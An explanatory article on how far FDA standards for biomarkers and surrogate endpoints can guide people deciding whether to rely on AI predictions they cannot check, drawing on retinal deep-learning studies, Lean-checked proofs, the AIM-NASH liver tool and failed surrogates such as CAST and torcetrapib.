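# How to trust AI predictions that humans cannot verify, using the standards for medical biomarkers

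## What does it mean to rely on a prediction that no human can check?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems make predictions that people cannot confirm by examining the same evidence. Doctors have faced a related problem for decades. They act on cholesterol levels and tumour scans because the outcomes they care about can take years to appear, and regulators have developed fairly detailed standards for when a measurement can be relied on in this way. Whether those standards also work for AI is an open question, and it matters to anyone who has to decide whether to act on such a prediction.

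An early and well-documented case concerns the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s, but they knew of no feature that would tell them whether a retina belonged to a man or a woman. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at Google trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, to distinguish men's retinas from women's. The team used photographs from 284,335 patients. About 48,000 were from UK Biobank, a research study of British volunteers, and the rest were from EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease. During training, the network predicted the patient's sex from a photograph, and software compared the prediction with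 the recorded answer and adjusted the network's 22 million numbers to reduce the error. The team then tested the network on patients it had not trained on, 12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, and got an AUC of 0.97 for sex in both groups.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC is about 0.97, so if one man and one woman are picked at random from the test patients, it gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score about 97% of the time.

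People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, or could not at the time. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues found that 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than a group of non-experts, until they received training. The machine result has held up. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reached an AUC of 0.93 with an off-the-shelf tool that required no programming. They noted that the task has no clinical use, since doctors have easier ways to learn a patient's sex.

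That last point is why anyone believed the network. UK Biobank already had each participant's sex on file, so the predictions could be scored by comparing them with its records. Such records are a *reference standard*, the best available determination of the truth, against which predictions are scored. A reference standard can still contain errors. UK Biobank's entries combine health-service records with participants' own reports, and for one photograph in Korot and colleagues' test set, the entry differed from the person's genetic sex. The network's prediction matched the genetic sex but was marked wrong. One photograph hardly matters, but a model that is more accurate than its reference standard will be marked wrong in cases like this, and the score alone can't distinguish them from real mistakes.

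### When the answer is missing

Now suppose the file did not exist. The network would return the same outputs in the same format, but no one could calculate an AUC. The *overseer*, the person or body that must decide whether to rely on an AI system's output, would have to reason from cases with known answers to cases without them.

AI safety researchers study this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which refers to methods for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors at the task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as giving accurate training supervision to models whose outputs people may no longer be able to verify efficiently. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) adds the requirement that the method stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning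 it is assessing. Most of the existing methods use AI systems to help with the checking.

A network that is accurate on known cases can fail on unknown ones, as an invented example shows. Two clinics supply equal numbers of eye photographs to train a network to predict patients' sex. At the first, nine patients in ten are men, and the camera leaves a faint dark rim around each picture. At the second, nine in ten are women, and the camera leaves no rim. A network that detected only the rim would be right about nine patients in ten, with an AUC of 0.9, but its output would have nothing to do with eyes. Statisticians call this *confounding*: a third factor, here the clinic, is associated with both the rim and the patient's sex, so the two appear related. If the network is then used at a new clinic where every picture has a rim and half the patients are women, it labels everyone a man and is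 right half the time. This change between the training data and the data the model is used on is called *distribution shift*, and here it exposes the confounding.

The camera model cannot explain the Google result of 0.97, though subtler confounders remain possible. UK Biobank used one model of camera and EyePACS used several, but the share of men differed only slightly between them, at 44.9% of patients in UK Biobank and 39.2% in EyePACS. A rule that recognised only which source a picture came from would therefore score about 0.52 across the training patients. Within UK Biobank, where the camera model was always the same, it would score 0.5.

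Distribution shift did reduce accuracy. Korot and colleagues trained their network on UK Biobank and tested it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a newer camera and had far more patients with eye disease. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. With only 252 photographs, the second figure could be off by about five points either way, which is too little to explain the drop. Most of the loss came from eyes with damage at the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of those eyes and 85.4% of the others. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used a mixed clinical population from the start and reported an AUC of only 0.80, so the 0.97 should be read as the result for one network on a particular set of patients.

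Korot and colleagues could detect the fall in accuracy only because Moorfields had recorded its patients' sex. The network returned its answer in the same form for damaged eyes as for healthy ones.

### Four kinds of unverifiable answer

How much trouble an overseer is in depends on why the answer is missing, and there are at least four situations.

**A machine can check the answer.** This happens mainly in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to computers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture with deep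 consequences for how the prime numbers are spread. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. There was no paper, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on four grounds: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is that same statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein ran his own full check and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

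The machine cannot settle whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The four grounds answer four questions from a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written after OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematics papers at once. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of those papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not cover the conjecture. People therefore still have to judge what the formal statement means, but they only have to read one statement carefully instead of 17 million lines.

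Some predictions can be checked only later. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict from retinal photographs who would have a major cardiac event within five years. They could check its predictions because UK Biobank had kept following its participants. Given a photograph of one patient who went on to have an event and one of a patient who did not, the network identified the patient who had the event 70% of the time, an AUC of 0.70 (Peng, 2018, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*).

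The evidence for the cardiac prediction is much weaker than the evidence on sex. UK Biobank recorded only 631 events, 150 of them in the test group, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.65 to 0.74. A standard European risk calculator scored 0.72. Age alone scored 0.66, and the team had shown that a network can estimate age from the same photographs to within about 3.3 years on average, so much of the cardiac prediction may come from estimating age.

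Waiting for outcomes also has problems. A hospital that adopted such a network today would not have its first full set of five-year outcomes for five years, and by then it would probably be using a different network. Doctors would also act on the scores in the meantime. If they gave a preventive drug to every patient with a high score and few of those patients had heart attacks, it would be hard to tell whether the drug had worked or the scores had been wrong.

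**Experts can check some predictions, but only with a lot of work.** Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs whether the company broke each law on a list. An expert could read the same pages and reach a verdict, but doing this for every output would defeat the purpose of having the model, and the work seems unreasonable even for a single training example. An overseer might still be able to get expert verdicts on fifty randomly chosen cases, which would be much more useful than having none.

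Relying on a prediction that no human can check means acting on it without ever learning whether it was right. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will have a heart attack unless she takes a drug. She takes it and stays well, so nobody will ever find out what would have happened otherwise. A randomised trial can still estimate the drug's average effect across a group by comparing many patients who got it with many who did not. For some other questions, even a trial is impossible. For example, no trial could test an AI system's account of why a long-dead official made a decision if the papers are gone.

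There is no sharp line between these situations, and one output can fall under several of them. Checking an AI's verdict on a company's records might take a month of expert time now, or no extra work in six years, when a court rules.

### The comparison with medicine

Doctors use some measurements in place of outcomes. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines a *biomarker*, such as blood pressure, as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to an exposure or treatment. The glossary distinguishes biomarkers from *clinical outcomes*, which describe how a person "feels, functions, or survives" and are what patients care about.

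A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure, usually a biomarker, that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters to patients. A trial of a heart drug might track cholesterol for a year instead of counting heart attacks for ten. The Health Journalism Glossary's *Surrogate endpoints* says trials usually do this because it is faster and cheaper than waiting for the events, and warns that such measures can mislead. A biomarker can serve as a risk marker if people with high values have more heart attacks. To serve as a surrogate, it must also respond to treatment in the right way, so that a drug that improves the marker also improves the patient's prospects. Google's retinal score had not been shown to meet this requirement, and Peng listed the effect of medicines and lifestyle changes on the predictions as work still to do.

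Biomarkers are most useful to an overseer as a model when the true answer is late or expensive. In both situations, someone can collect pairs of stand-ins and true answers for the same cases, and study how closely one follows the other before relying on the stand-in alone. Medicine has done this for a long time and has made instructive mistakes. The comparison adds little for a computer-checked proof, because no stand-in is involved. When the answer never arrives, there are no pairs to collect, and medicine's methods can help only where a question about one case can be turned into a question about averages, as with the patient and her drug. Otherwise, the overseer has to use evidence from similar questions that do have answers and hope they are similar enough.

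The table sets out the correspondence, with the cardiac prediction as the example.

| In medicine | In the oversight of AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biomarker | AI output | The network's risk score for one patient |
| Clinical outcome | Truth that nobody has observed | Whether that patient has a cardiac event within five years |
| Treatment decision | Deployment decision | Whether a hospital uses the score to choose patients for preventive drugs |
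| New treatment | Change to the model or its setting | A retrained network, a new camera, a clinic with sicker patients |

This is an argument by analogy, so it needs testing row by row, and the first row already fits somewhat imperfectly. A cholesterol test measures a known substance, and biologists can say a fair amount about how that substance damages arteries, but nobody can say with the same confidence what a retinal network measures. Four years after the Google result, Korot and colleagues still wrote that clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas.

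The comparison in the last row is the least secure, because a new drug changes the patient but not the blood test, whereas retraining changes the test itself. They share a row because either can break the link between the number and the outcome while the number still looks normal. If that similarity is enough, an overseer should treat a retrained model much as a regulator treats a new kind of drug, and ask for fresh evidence that the link still holds. This would be a heavy demand, since AI companies retrain their models far more often than new kinds of drug appear.

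## What does the FDA require before a biomarker may be relied on?

If we ask for fresh evidence whenever a measure or its setting changes, we need to decide how much is enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal procedure for deciding this for biomarkers. For a long time it considered biomarkers only drug by drug, as published evidence accumulated. In 2007 its drug centre set up a programme to judge a biomarker separately from any one drug, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 gave the process a legal basis.

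The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), a draft guidance on the evidence it expects, defines *qualification* as the agency's finding that a biomarker can be relied on for a specific interpretation and application within a stated *context of use*. The context of use is the exact statement of what a biomarker is used for, on whom, and for which decision. The evidence a developer must supply depends largely on that statement.

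### From letter of intent to decision

A developer starts by submitting a letter of intent that explains what drug developers need that they don't already have, describes the biomarker and how to measure it, and summarises the evidence so far. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI) Outline of suggested Content Elements* (2026) limits the description of the context of use to 500 characters and asks for a flow diagram of the decision, including any cut-off values. The FDA publishes the letter's executive summary.

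If the FDA accepts the letter, the developer submits a qualification plan describing the studies that will supply the missing evidence. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the developer runs the studies and submits the results in a full qualification package. The FDA's target is to review the letter within three months, the plan within six and the full package within ten, according to *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, a report in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet.

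Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it in any drug programme that fits the context of use, without proving its value again. Qualification does not cover ordinary medical care, such as choosing a patient's treatment, and it does not approve any particular test for sale.

### Evidence in proportion to risk

Under the 2018 framework, how strong the evidence has to be depends on the need for the biomarker, its context of use, the benefits if it works and the risks if it doesn't. When the benefits far outweigh the risks, or when a trial has other safeguards, the FDA may accept more uncertainty.

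One example is a blood test meant to warn early that a drug is poisoning people. Trial participants may be seriously harmed if the test misses the damage, and a company may abandon a good drug if the test raises a false alarm. Using the new test alongside existing safety checks reduces both risks, so the test needs less evidence than it would if it replaced those checks.

The FDA sets no minimum accuracy for biomarkers. It looks at how strongly the biomarker is associated with the outcome, whether independent data confirm the association, and whether there is a plausible biological reason for it. One minimum would be hard to defend for both a test used to help choose a dose and a test used to decide whether a drug works.

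The FDA appears never to have finalised this framework. In 2018 it said it expected to issue a revised draft, but the FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) does not include one among the new and revised drafts planned for 2026. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists four topics that the drug centre added in July, and the framework is not among them. These lists cover only drafts, so they don't rule out a final version. FDA guidance is a set of recommendations, and developers may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

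### Seven categories of biomarker

Every context of use begins with one of seven categories from the BEST glossary.

| Category | What it indicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility/risk | Whether a healthy person may develop a disease | A marker of future type 1 diabetes |
| Diagnostic | Whether a person has a disease | Blood sugar, for diabetes |
| Monitoring | How a disease changes over repeated measurements | Amount of HIV in the blood |
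| Prognostic | How a disease is likely to progress | A marker of rapid decline in Alzheimer's disease |
| Predictive | Who is likely to respond to a particular treatment | A tumour mutation that a drug targets |
| Pharmacodynamic/response | Whether the body has responded to a treatment | Fall in blood pressure on a drug |
| Safety | Whether a treatment is causing harm | A liver enzyme that rises with liver injury |

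The glossary uses "predictive" more narrowly than AI researchers do. Google's cardiac score predicts heart attacks, but by the glossary's definitions it is a susceptibility/risk biomarker for people without heart disease and a prognostic biomarker for people who have it. It would be a predictive biomarker only if it identified who would benefit from a particular drug.

A surrogate endpoint is a pharmacodynamic/response biomarker, and it needs much stronger evidence than a prognostic marker. Suppose a company needs to observe 200 heart attacks to find out whether its drug prevents them. If one patient in ten has a heart attack during the trial, the company must recruit 2,000 people. A prognostic marker that identified patients with twice that risk would cut the number to 1,000.

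If the marker is worthless, the 1,000 patients will have about 100 heart attacks, and the trial will be too small. That is a costly mistake, but the company can notice the problem halfway through, when there will have been about 50 heart attacks instead of the expected 100, and recruit more patients. Because the trial still counts heart attacks, the bad marker is unlikely to make a useless drug look effective.

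If the company uses a surrogate endpoint such as cholesterol, it may record too few heart attacks to tell whether the drug prevents them. The FDA could then approve the drug because it lowered cholesterol. If lowering cholesterol this way does nothing for the heart, the trial will not reveal the mistake, and patients may take the drug for years before anyone finds out.

The FDA can therefore accept a biomarker for a modest use first and a more demanding one later. It gives the example of a response marker that it first qualifies for choosing doses and then, with more evidence, for use as a trial endpoint. A surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, a faster route to market, but only a surrogate that has been shown to predict benefit can support traditional approval.

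An overseer can classify AI outputs in the same way. A hospital might use a network's risk score to decide which patients a cardiologist sees first, or use the score in place of the cardiologist. The network is equally accurate in both cases, but its errors are much less likely to be noticed in the second.

### Repairing a bad context of use

In January 2026 the agency published a list of ten common faults, the FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026). An invented statement for Google's retinal score can show most of them:

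> The retinal score identifies and monitors people at risk of heart disease and related conditions, helping doctors and drug companies make better decisions.

This covers several diseases and at least two uses, and it names no patient population. Helping doctors treat patients is outside the programme, and so is helping companies with their internal decisions. The statement also ignores the required structure, which starts with a biomarker category and then gives the purpose. The letter-of-intent outline recommends adding the target population and the type of study. A better version would be:

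> This susceptibility/risk biomarker is meant to select participants for phase 3 trials of preventive drugs from adults aged 40 to 69 who have no known cardiovascular disease but are at raised risk of a major cardiac event within five years.

From this version, the developer knows that the evidence must come from adults in that age range without known heart disease, followed for five years. Results from a diabetic screening service would not be enough on their own, however many photographs it had. A trial designer can also see that the statement does not cover a trial in 30-year-olds.

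Two of the ten faults are lacking a scientific rationale and failing to show a benefit over existing methods, and rewording the submission cannot fix either. The retinal score was no more accurate than a standard risk calculator, so its developer would have to show some other advantage, such as lower cost.

The FDA's examples of good statements include limits. One is for glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps show whether a drug is injuring the liver in people whose usual liver tests are hard to read because of muscle damage. The statement says that the enzyme should be used with the standard tests and that nobody has studied it in patients with existing liver disease. AI developers could easily add similar limits to their own claims.

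### Analytical and clinical validation

A developer has to validate both the measurement and its intended meaning. *Analytical validation* is evidence that a tool accurately and repeatably measures what it is supposed to measure. *Clinical validation* is evidence that the measurement tracks the condition or outcome of interest.

A tool can pass one and fail the other. The invented network in the previous section, which detected a dark rim around each photograph, might detect that rim very well and give the same answer every time, on every computer, without giving a doctor any information about the patient. Conversely, a substance in the blood may track a disease, but the available test may be too erratic to measure it.

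The FDA treats a biomarker test as a system with three parts: the source material, the procedure that produces the measurement, and the method of interpreting it. Any of these can introduce errors, so analytical validation of a neural network that reads retinal photographs would have to cover how the patient was positioned, which camera took the photograph, and which version of the software read it.

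Researchers need a reliable test before they can choose a cut-off, and they need the cut-off before they can finish validating the test. The FDA wants the studies that confirm a biomarker's link with the outcome to use a validated test, because a noisy measurement can hide a real link. It also asks for an analysis plan written before the analysts see the relevant data, and it warns that testing many candidate biomarkers at once will make some look better than they are.

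This division fits AI imperfectly. A laboratory can check a cholesterol test on a sample with a known amount of cholesterol. A photograph has no known amount of "retinal cardiac risk", so researchers can only judge the accuracy of the network's number by waiting to see who has a heart attack, which is clinical validation. Analytical validation is then mostly a check of repeatability, which software achieves fairly easily when the image stays the same.

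Under the framework, when a biomarker combines several measurements and gives some more weight than others, the developer should also explain the biological rationale for the weights. That is reasonable for a score made from five blood tests, but the developer of a neural network may not be able to do it, and nobody could do it for the 22 million numbers in Google's network.

The FDA is more flexible about imperfect reference standards. Researchers commonly judge new markers of drug-induced kidney injury by comparing them with creatinine, a waste product in the blood, although creatinine levels can stay normal despite an injury or rise without one. In such cases the FDA considers all the available evidence together, so researchers can still show that a new marker is better than the standard it was compared with.

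### AIM-NASH

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) announced that it had qualified its first AI drug development tool. The tool, PathAI's AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had adopted a favourable opinion on the tool that February.

Pathologists score these biopsies by looking at stained slices of liver. They grade fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (swelling of liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. According to the EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), agreement between pathologists is poor to moderate for inflammation and ballooning, and a pathologist who reads the same slide twice may score it differently the second time.

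PathAI first trained networks to mark features such as fat and scar tissue on the slides, using 116,346 annotations from 76 pathologists. It then trained other networks to turn those features into scores, using scores from ten liver pathologists. This second stage also estimated each pathologist's bias, such as a habit of scoring high, and the finished tool leaves those biases out.

The company set pass marks and then tested the models on slides from drug trials that had supplied no training data. Next, it locked the software, so that the same image should always produce the same score, and began formal validation. One study tested the algorithm by itself, and the final clinical study tested it as trials would use it, with a pathologist reviewing its scores.

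The reference standard in almost all of these studies was a panel. Two expert pathologists read each slide, and a third decided when they disagreed. PathAI then checked whether the tool's scores or individual pathologists' scores were closer to the panel's.

PathAI measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. Its version divides the average gap between two sets of scores by the average gap expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers differ by 0.4 of a grade on average, and chance alone would produce a gap of 1.2, then kappa is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67.

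In the clinical study, AIM-NASH was non-inferior to individual pathologists for scarring and fat, meaning that its agreement with the panel was not worse than theirs by more than a margin set beforehand. It was superior for inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to score consistently. The FDA said more cautiously that assisted readings and individual pathologists' readings compared similarly with expert consensus.

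"Superior" here means closer to the panel. If the tool had detected real ballooning that all three experts missed, the study would have counted it as an error. The design can show that AIM-NASH is a more consistent reader than a typical pathologist, but not that it detects more than the panel does.

#### What the pathologist has to do

Under the agreed context of use, AIM-NASH assists a single central pathologist, who must check that the sample is usable, look for other disease, and accept or reject each score. PathAI's original proposal also called the tool an aid, but the agreed text spells out the duty to accept or reject scores and restricts the tool to slides scanned on one model of scanner.

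This duty is weaker than it sounds because, under the workflow the EMA reviewed, a pathologist accepts the tool's score when it is within one point of their own. If the gap is two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score stands. But one point is half the scale for ballooning, and MASH trials commonly count a one-stage improvement in scarring as a success. The tool's score could therefore determine whether a patient counts as improved, even though the pathologist would have scored the slide differently.

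Pathologists have so far rejected a negligible number of the tool's scores. This could mean that the tool seldom makes large errors or that pathologists tend to defer to it. The count alone is not enough to tell which. The EMA advised companies to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when they use only the AI scores for slides where pathologists rejected them.

The EMA's opinion applies only to the locked version of the tool. A major change, such as adding a substantial amount of training data, might require a new qualification, and the agency has no lighter procedure for updates. Companies must document even minor changes when they apply to sell a drug tested with the tool.

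#### Why this does not settle the superhuman case

AIM-NASH automates scoring that pathologists already do. A pathologist can look at the features the software has marked on a slide and form an opinion about them. Experts had used these scores in trials long before PathAI automated them, so the company could rely on existing reasons for thinking that the scores matter to patients. It mainly had to show that its tool gave the scores experts would give.

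Suppose instead that a network looked at the same biopsy and predicted liver failure within ten years, from patterns no pathologist could see. Neither one pathologist nor a panel of three could judge whether the prediction was right. The developer would need patients whose outcomes were known, and would have to either use old slides with long follow-up or wait ten years. AIM-NASH is a useful precedent for fixing the version, the scanner and the pass marks in advance, but its reference standard could not be used here.

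### The framework for AI credibility

Qualification covers tools that many companies will share. In January 2025 the agency proposed a more general method for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question the model will help answer.
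2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Risk in the third step depends on *model influence*, which is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how bad a wrong answer would be. The FDA rates the consequence without regard to how the model is used, so adding a human reviewer can reduce the influence but does not change the consequence.

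In one of the agency's two hypothetical cases, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants and send them home. The model's influence is high because nothing else would inform the choice, and the consequence is high because a mistake could kill someone. The model is therefore high-risk.

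Drug B comes in vials, and a camera system with an AI model checks that each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also directly measures a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

The plan should include more evidence when the risk is higher. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for details of the model's design and training data, including how people labelled the data. The test data should be independent of the training data, for example from another trial or health system. Every accuracy figure should have a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the developer should test the person and the model together.

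If the evidence falls short at the seventh step, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, train on more data, put controls in place or change the model. Otherwise it has to narrow or abandon the context of use.

The two cases are easier than those facing an overseer of superhuman AI. A person can measure the volume in a vial. If participants react badly to Drug A, they will generally do so soon enough for the company to learn that the model was wrong, though perhaps too late to protect those participants. When no such check exists, the overseer can still reduce the model's influence by requiring other evidence to agree with it. For example, a hospital could act on a retinal score only when age and blood pressure also suggested high risk. But a superhuman model is most valuable when it correctly contradicts the ordinary evidence, and this rule would discard those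 predictions.

The framework was still a draft in mid-2026, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had left its AI plans uncertain. In January, the FDA and the EMA had jointly issued ten broad principles for AI in drug development (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). Under an executive order, the FDA now also calls the whole field of AI "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so the phrase in an FDA document does not mean that a system outperforms people.

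### The programme's record

The FDA has qualified few biomarkers. On January 1, 2026, it listed 63 biomarker projects in development and 11 qualified biomarkers, according to Pink Sheet. Eight of the 11 qualified under the process that predated the 2016 law. The FDA granted three qualifications in the last two months of 2025, for AIM-NASH, for the liver-injury enzyme, and for bone mineral density as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Bone density was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify through the programme, and the decision came almost a year late.

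The review targets add up to 19 months, not counting the time developers spend running studies. AIM-NASH took five years. Michael Montalto, PathAI's former chief scientific officer, blamed long gaps between stages and uncertainty about what validation the agency would accept. The programme has no dedicated funding from drug company fees, and FDA staff have said reviews stall when specialists are unavailable. About half of the continuing projects had not got past an accepted letter of intent.

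A well-staffed agency could apply the same evidence requirements faster, so these delays do not show that the requirements are too strict. Public disclosure also discourages developers, who may not want competitors to read about their tools. Companies can still present a biomarker in an individual drug application, so the small number of qualifications understates how often the FDA relies on biomarkers.

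Reformers have proposed more money, and Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* proposes tiers of qualification that match the evidence required to the risk. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who was a contact for the draft AI guidance, has suggested that the agency qualify a measurement method once for all companies. Each company would then only have to show that the measurement was clinically valid for the disease it was targeting. This would save a lot of repeated work for a tool like AIM-NASH, but less for a network whose measurement has no meaning apart from the outcome it predicts.

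Slow review would be a more serious problem for general AI systems than for tools that read biopsies. Montalto noted that the technology changes so fast that developers cannot be sure a market for their tool will still exist after five years. A blood test can remain useful for decades after it qualifies, but an AI company may replace its model several times before a five-year review ends.

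## Why is a strong correlation with the outcome not enough?

The FDA demands more evidence for surrogate endpoints than for other biomarkers, partly because doctors have trusted several surrogates that misled them, and some of those mistakes killed people. Those surrogates were associated with the outcome, but an association doesn't show that changing the surrogate will change the outcome. For example, people with tobacco-stained fingers get more lung cancer, so the stains could serve as a risk marker, but not as a surrogate, because scrubbing them off would not prevent cancer.

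### The CAST trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs of this class after heart attacks, a use the FDA had not approved.

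The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning on people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first confirmed that a drug could suppress each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

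That first step ruled out the explanation that the drugs had failed to suppress the extra beats. Fainting, new heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor following one patient would probably have seen a steadier heart trace and nothing alarming until the patient died. The researchers did not know why the drugs were killing people.

Evidence that a biomarker fails, like evidence that it works, applies to a specific context of use. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the CAST result to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied.

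### Torcetrapib

Cholesterol travels through the blood in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. Heart attacks are more common in people with more LDL cholesterol and less common in people with more HDL cholesterol. Trials had already shown that statins, which lower LDL by about 30%, reduce deaths. The drug torcetrapib was meant to lower LDL and raise HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles to LDL particles.

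The case for torcetrapib rested on human genetics and animal experiments as well as correlation. According to *Obicetrapib*, a review of this class of drugs, researchers had found that people born without working CETP had very high HDL and less heart disease. In animal experiments, removing the CETP gene slowed artery disease and adding it sped the disease up.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports on ILLUMINATE, a trial of 15,067 patients. Half took torcetrapib with a statin and half took the statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. But patients in that group had heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of the others, and died at 1.58 times the rate. The organisers stopped the trial in December 2006. *Improving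 Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, or about 90 extra events and 30 extra deaths among the roughly 7,500 people who took torcetrapib.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points on average and raised aldosterone, a hormone that can increase blood pressure. Blocking CETP probably didn't cause the rise in pressure, since the drug also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP. This suggests the surrogate was sound and the drug had an unlucky side effect.

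*High-Density Lipoprotein* disputes that explanation, arguing that the side effect would have had to cancel a huge expected benefit before causing any net harm. The calculation is rough because it assumes that deaths fall almost in proportion to the percentage change in cholesterol. The paper's better argument is that dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. Both explanations may be partly right, since raising HDL might do little for the heart and torcetrapib might separately have harmed it.

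### Bevacizumab

Bevacizumab (Avastin) slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. Its breast cancer trials used *progression-free survival* as the surrogate, which is the time until a patient's cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Growing tumours kill people, so a drug that delays their growth should help patients live longer.

In the E2100 trial, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy delayed progression by 5.5 months in women whose breast cancer had spread, but the trial did not show that they lived longer. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against the drug, but the agency approved it in February 2008 through accelerated approval, the route for surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The FDA created this route for serious diseases in 1992, during the HIV epidemic. Companies that use it must run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw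 the approval if those trials don't confirm it.

Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) collected the results in *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits*. In the table, a hazard ratio of 0.87 means women on bevacizumab died at 0.87 times the rate of the other women. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial and chemotherapy | Women enrolled | Extra months before progression | Hazard ratio for death |
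|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1, taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |
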